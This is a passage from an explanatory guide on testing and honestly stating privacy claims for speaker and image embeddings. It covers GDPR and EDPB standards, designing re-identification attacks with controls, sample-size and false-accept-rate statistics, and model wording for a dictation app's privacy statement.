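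The court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because the coding may prevent the recipient from identifying anybody. But it also held that the agency's duty to inform people depended on the agency's own position when it collected the comments. The agency knew then who had written the comments, so it had to tell those people about the recipient, Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

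A company that sends voice vectors to a cloud provider can't rely much on this ruling. According to the EDPB, a provider that processes data on a company's behalf must treat them as personal if they are personal for the company. The company usually knows which account each vector came from. An independent research institute that receives the vectors without account numbers might be in a better position, as long as it can't identify the speakers and isn't likely to pass the data to someone who can.

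The definition of personal data may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes an amendment under which data would not necessarily be personal even if they could be used to identify somebody. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the amendment (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The member states announced their position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports that they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymised data. The existing definition applies for now, and final negotiations can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

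### When features are biometric data

The GDPR defines *biometric data* as personal data that result from specific technical processing of somebody's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. It forbids using such data to uniquely identify somebody unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

A bank that stores speaker embeddings to recognise callers clearly meets both conditions. A fraud team that uses CLIP vectors of photographs to find copied backgrounds doesn't have that purpose. Its vectors are biometric data only if they allow unique identification, which a matching test measures. If the team later used the same stored vectors to look for a particular person, the stricter rules would apply.

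A thorough audit that finds a leak is evidence that the features allow identification, so a company may prefer a weak test that finds nothing. The documentation rules partly counteract this incentive, since a regulator who sees that a company tested only weak attacks can reject its claim.

### Start with the claim and the attacker

The failures of past privacy claims suggest what a better test should include. Suppose a company makes a dictation app. The user's phone turns each utterance into a vector of 256 numbers, removes as much of the speaker's identity as it can, and sends the result to a server, which writes out the words. The company wants to tell users that the vectors don't reveal whose voice they came from.

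Before testing, the company should write down:

- what the attacker sees: one vector or months of them, with or without account numbers;
- what the attacker already has: how many named recordings of the target, and how old they are;
- what the attacker knows about the encoder and the protection, and how much computing power they can use;
- what counts as success, such as matching the right person at a false accept rate (FAR) of 1 in 10,000;
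- which result would make the company drop the claim.

The last item prevents the company from adjusting the claim to fit the result. George and colleagues, for example, wrote "near-chance" although CLIP's result on one collection missed the target they had set.

The legal test helps determine which attacker to consider. An employee who copies the server's database would see every vector from every user, so a test with one vector per person would be too easy to pass. The vectors also have to preserve the words, because the server transcribes them. The company can therefore make a claim only about voices, not about what people say.

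### Check that the attack can succeed

An attack may fail because the features are private or because the attack is broken. A *positive control* helps tell these apart. In the dictation audit, a strong speaker recogniser would analyse the original recordings, with the same people, enrolment samples and threshold as the real test. If it normally accepts 90% of true matches but accepts only 40% here, the recordings are probably too short or noisy, and a failed attack on the protected vectors would be little evidence of privacy. George and colleagues used ArcFace and AdaFace in this way.

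The auditor should also train each attack on unprotected vectors, where it should succeed. This shows that the attack works when identity is easy to find, but not that it can detect a faint trace. To test that, the auditor can add a weak pattern, different for each person, to the protected vectors of, say, 5% of the people in both the training and test groups, and check whether the attack identifies those people. Repeating this with weaker patterns shows roughly how small a leak the attack can detect.

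If a control fails, the audit has produced no result, and the company can't report it as evidence of privacy.

Controls wouldn't catch every weak attack. Akbari and colleagues' neural networks worked on ordinary vectors but missed a leak in erased ones that a support vector machine found. An audit therefore needs several kinds of attack, each trained from the start on protected vectors:

| Attack | Reason to include it |
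|---|---|
| Linear matcher | It found matches in erased CLIP vectors that a neural network missed |
| Nearest neighbours and support vector machines | They beat neural networks on some erased text vectors |
| Large pretrained recogniser, adapted to protected data | It won against six of the seven systems in the Attacker Challenge |
| Any of these on fewer dimensions | Reducing dimensions often raised accuracy in Akbari and colleagues' tests |
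| Reversing the defence with its published formula | It restored most of the signal that MiMiC had hidden |
| Rebuilding the speech, then running a recogniser | It may help when direct matching fails |

The simplest way to combine the results is to count a person as identified if any attack succeeds, but then the false matches add up. Six attacks, each with a FAR of 1 in 10,000, could have a combined FAR of up to 6 in 10,000, so the auditor has to set the thresholds for the combined rate.

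### How many people to test

The people in the test must not appear in the attack's training data or in the data the developer used to tune its defence. If the developer adjusts the defence until the attack fails on a certain group, the result shows only that the defence works for that group. An outside auditor can prevent this by keeping the test recordings secret until both the defence and the attacks are final.

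Suppose the attack identifies none of 80 people. If the true share of identifiable users is *p*, and the 80 are a random sample of users, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) = 3.7%

The result is compatible with 37,000 identifiable people among a million users. It is also compatible with a true accept rate of 3.7% at a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000, which would make a match 370 times as likely for the right person as for a wrong one. For large samples, the upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of people tested.

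| People tested, none identified | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

With 2 successes among 80 people, the limit rises to about 7.7%.

Collecting more recordings per person doesn't solve the problem. With 20 recordings from each of the 80 people, an auditor might count 1,600 failed attempts and calculate a limit of 0.19%. But suppose the defence always fails for 3% of users, perhaps because their voices are unusual, and always works for the rest. A random group of 80 has an 8.7% chance (0.97⁸⁰) of including none of those users. Every attempt in such an audit would fail, even with a thousand recordings per person.

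The sample also has to resemble the users. If the 80 people are young native speakers with good microphones, the limit applies only to users like them.

### Measuring a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000

The auditor also needs recordings from enough people to set the threshold. With 80 people and 20 recordings of each, there are 1,264,000 pairs of recordings from different people, but they come from only 3,160 pairs of people. If Ana sounds like Ben, all 400 pairs of their recordings may be false matches.

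Pairs of people aren't independent either, because Ana appears in 79 of them. To show with 95% confidence that the FAR is at most 1 in 10,000, an auditor would need about 30,000 independent pairs without a false match. That takes about 60,000 people if nobody may appear in two pairs, but an auditor who wrongly treats all pairs as independent would think 246 people were enough.

The realistic number lies between these extremes and depends on how evenly the false matches are spread. Let *F* be the FAR, *n* the number of people and *c* the unevenness, meaning the standard deviation of individual people's false match rates divided by their average. If the auditor compares each pair of people once, standard results for averages over pairs give approximately

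(relative error)² ≈ 4c²/n + 2/(n²F)

The first term reflects which people happen to be in the sample, and the second reflects chance in individual comparisons. The next table compares false matches spread evenly across the population (*c* = 0) with false matches that all occur within one tenth of it, for example among speakers with the same rare accent (*c* = 3).

| People | Pairs of people | Expected false matches | Typical error, even spread | Typical error, uneven spread |
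|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3,160 | 0.3 | 178% | 190% |
| 250 | 31,125 | 3 | 57% | 68% |
| 1,500 | 1,124,250 | 112 | 9% | 18% |
| 4,100 | 8,402,950 | 840 | 3% | 10% |

To estimate the FAR to within about 10%, an auditor therefore needs roughly 1,400 people in the best case and 4,100 if the false matches are uneven. Loosening the FAR target to 1 in 1,000 only lowers the uneven figure to about 3,700, because the first term doesn't depend on *F*.

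These people should be separate from those in the final test. The dictation company would need about 8,000 people in total: 4,100 to set the threshold, 3,000 to test and perhaps 1,000 to train the attacks. That is more than the 5,994 speakers on whom Rahman and colleagues trained their classifiers. A company with fewer volunteers can still run a useful audit, but it has to make a weaker claim.

### Give the attacker more data

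A test with one protected sample per person can miss a leak that grows with every sample. Suppose an attack's equal error rate (EER) on a single vector is 45%, which sounds close to chance. Suppose also that its scores for true and false pairs follow two normal distributions with the same spread. If the attacker knows that *m* vectors come from the same unknown person and adds up their scores, the distance between the distributions grows *m* times but the spread grows only √m times. The EER then falls:

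| Vectors from the same person | EER |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 20 | 29% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 400 | 0.6% |

A user who dictates 20 sentences a day produces 400 vectors in under three weeks. The real decline will usually be slower, because vectors from the same microphone or the same day share errors that don't average out. Even so, a high EER on single samples is poor evidence about a database with hundreds of vectors per user.

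The audit should therefore repeat the attack with 1, 5, 20 and 100 protected vectors per person, and separately with more enrolment recordings. If the attack is still improving at the largest size tested, the company cannot support a claim about users with more data than that. In the dictation app, an attacker can use the account number to see which vectors belong together. Deleting the number makes pooling harder, though an attacker may still be able to group the vectors by their similarity or by the dictated words.

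### The people with the least protection

Averages are also a legal problem. The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, and it counts an attack as successful even if it works against only one person.

The EDPB gives an example in which an attacker infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees, but the result is accurate for only one of them and the attacker can't tell which. It doesn't regard this attack as effective. An auditor should therefore report how often the attacker's confident answers are right, as Lermen and colleagues did when they linked forum users to their LinkedIn profiles. An attacker who identifies 1% of people and can tell which identifications are correct is a greater threat than one who is right 5% of the time but can't tell which answers are correct.

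Finding the most exposed people requires a second round of testing. Suppose the attack succeeds 5% of the time for everybody, and the auditor makes 20 attempts on each of 80 people. There is a 72% chance that, by luck alone, it will succeed at least 4 times against at least one person, who will then appear at least four times as exposed as the average. The auditor should retest the people with the highest rates on new recordings. If their rates stay high, the defence probably protects them less.

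Results for groups, such as women or non-native speakers, need enough people in each group. If an audit includes 10 older women and identifies none of them, the upper limit on their identification rate is still 26%.

### Outside attackers and an expiry date

A company's engineers may not look very hard for attacks on their own product. In the Attacker Challenge, outside teams beat the organisers' attacker without extra knowledge. The dictation company could run a similar challenge by giving outsiders the code, a description of the defence and a large set of protected training vectors, while keeping the names in the test set secret.

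The company should also record how much effort went into the attacks, including the number of teams, their working time, their computing budgets and the methods that failed. This helps a regulator judge a negative result, since an unclaimed prize may only mean that nobody tried. Publishing the attacks' similarity scores would also help, as Šterns and colleagues suggest.

Any result also goes out of date. The EDPB notes that re-identification usually gets easier over time, and that anonymised data can become personal again if the likelihood of re-identification is no longer insignificant. It therefore recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically and building in safety margins. The EER of VoicePrivacy's baseline B4 fell by about half within two years, though partly because the test changed.

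A one-year limit seems reasonable for a neural defence without a formal guarantee, although no regulator has set one. Some events should end the claim earlier:

- a new version of the encoder or the defence;
- a published attack that works on similar features;
- a data leak that gives attackers more recordings of users;
- new kinds of users, or more vectors per user than the audit covered.

Re-testing can't protect vectors that have already leaked, because the company can't add protection to stolen copies. Someone who copied the database in 2026 can attack it with the methods of 2030. A company that treats its evidence as valid for one year should keep the vectors for much less than a year, so that there is less to steal once the evidence is out of date.

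### Wording the claim

The dictation company might be tempted to write:

> Voice features are fully anonymised on your device. They contain no personal information and cannot be traced back to any user.

No audit could support this claim, because "cannot" covers every possible attacker and "any user" covers people unlike those in the test. "Anonymised" is a legal conclusion, and it is wrong here because the server receives the vectors with an account number. The EDPB tells companies not to describe data as "anonymous", "de-identified" or "de-personalised" if people are still identifiable.

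Suppose the company ran the full audit, with the following invented results. It could then write:

> The app sends vectors to our server, which uses them to transcribe what you said. In November 2026, an outside team tested whether these vectors also reveal who was speaking. The team trained six attacks on protected vectors from 1,000 people and tested them on 3,000 other adults who speak British English. The attackers had 20 named recordings of each person, made on a different day. Together, the attacks produced about 1 false match per 10,000 comparisons. With one vector per person, they matched none of the 3,000 correctly, so we estimate with 95% confidence that they would match fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar speakers. With 100 vectors per person, they matched 12 people correctly. We therefore treat the vectors as personal data and delete each one after transcription. We have not tested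 children or other languages. This statement expires on 30 November 2027, or earlier if we change the encoder.

The 12 matches are 0.4% of the people tested, which is 40 times the rate an attacker would get by guessing. At that rate, about 4,000 of a million users with as many stored vectors would be matched. The statement would sound better without this result, but the result is the reason to delete the vectors.

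Other common claims also need more detail. A developer who claims "near chance" should report the measured rate, the chance rate and the number of people. A developer who claims "mathematically guaranteed" should report the privacy parameter, the number of releases the guarantee covers and any part of the output it leaves out. The claim "contains only what the task needs" is little evidence about identity, since Stadler and colleagues showed that useful features usually reveal more than the task's answer.

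A small developer with 80 volunteers can also honestly claim that a named set of attacks identified none of them from one vector each, and that up to 3.7% of similar users might still be identifiable. It would have to add that 80 people are too few to measure a FAR of 1 in 10,000.
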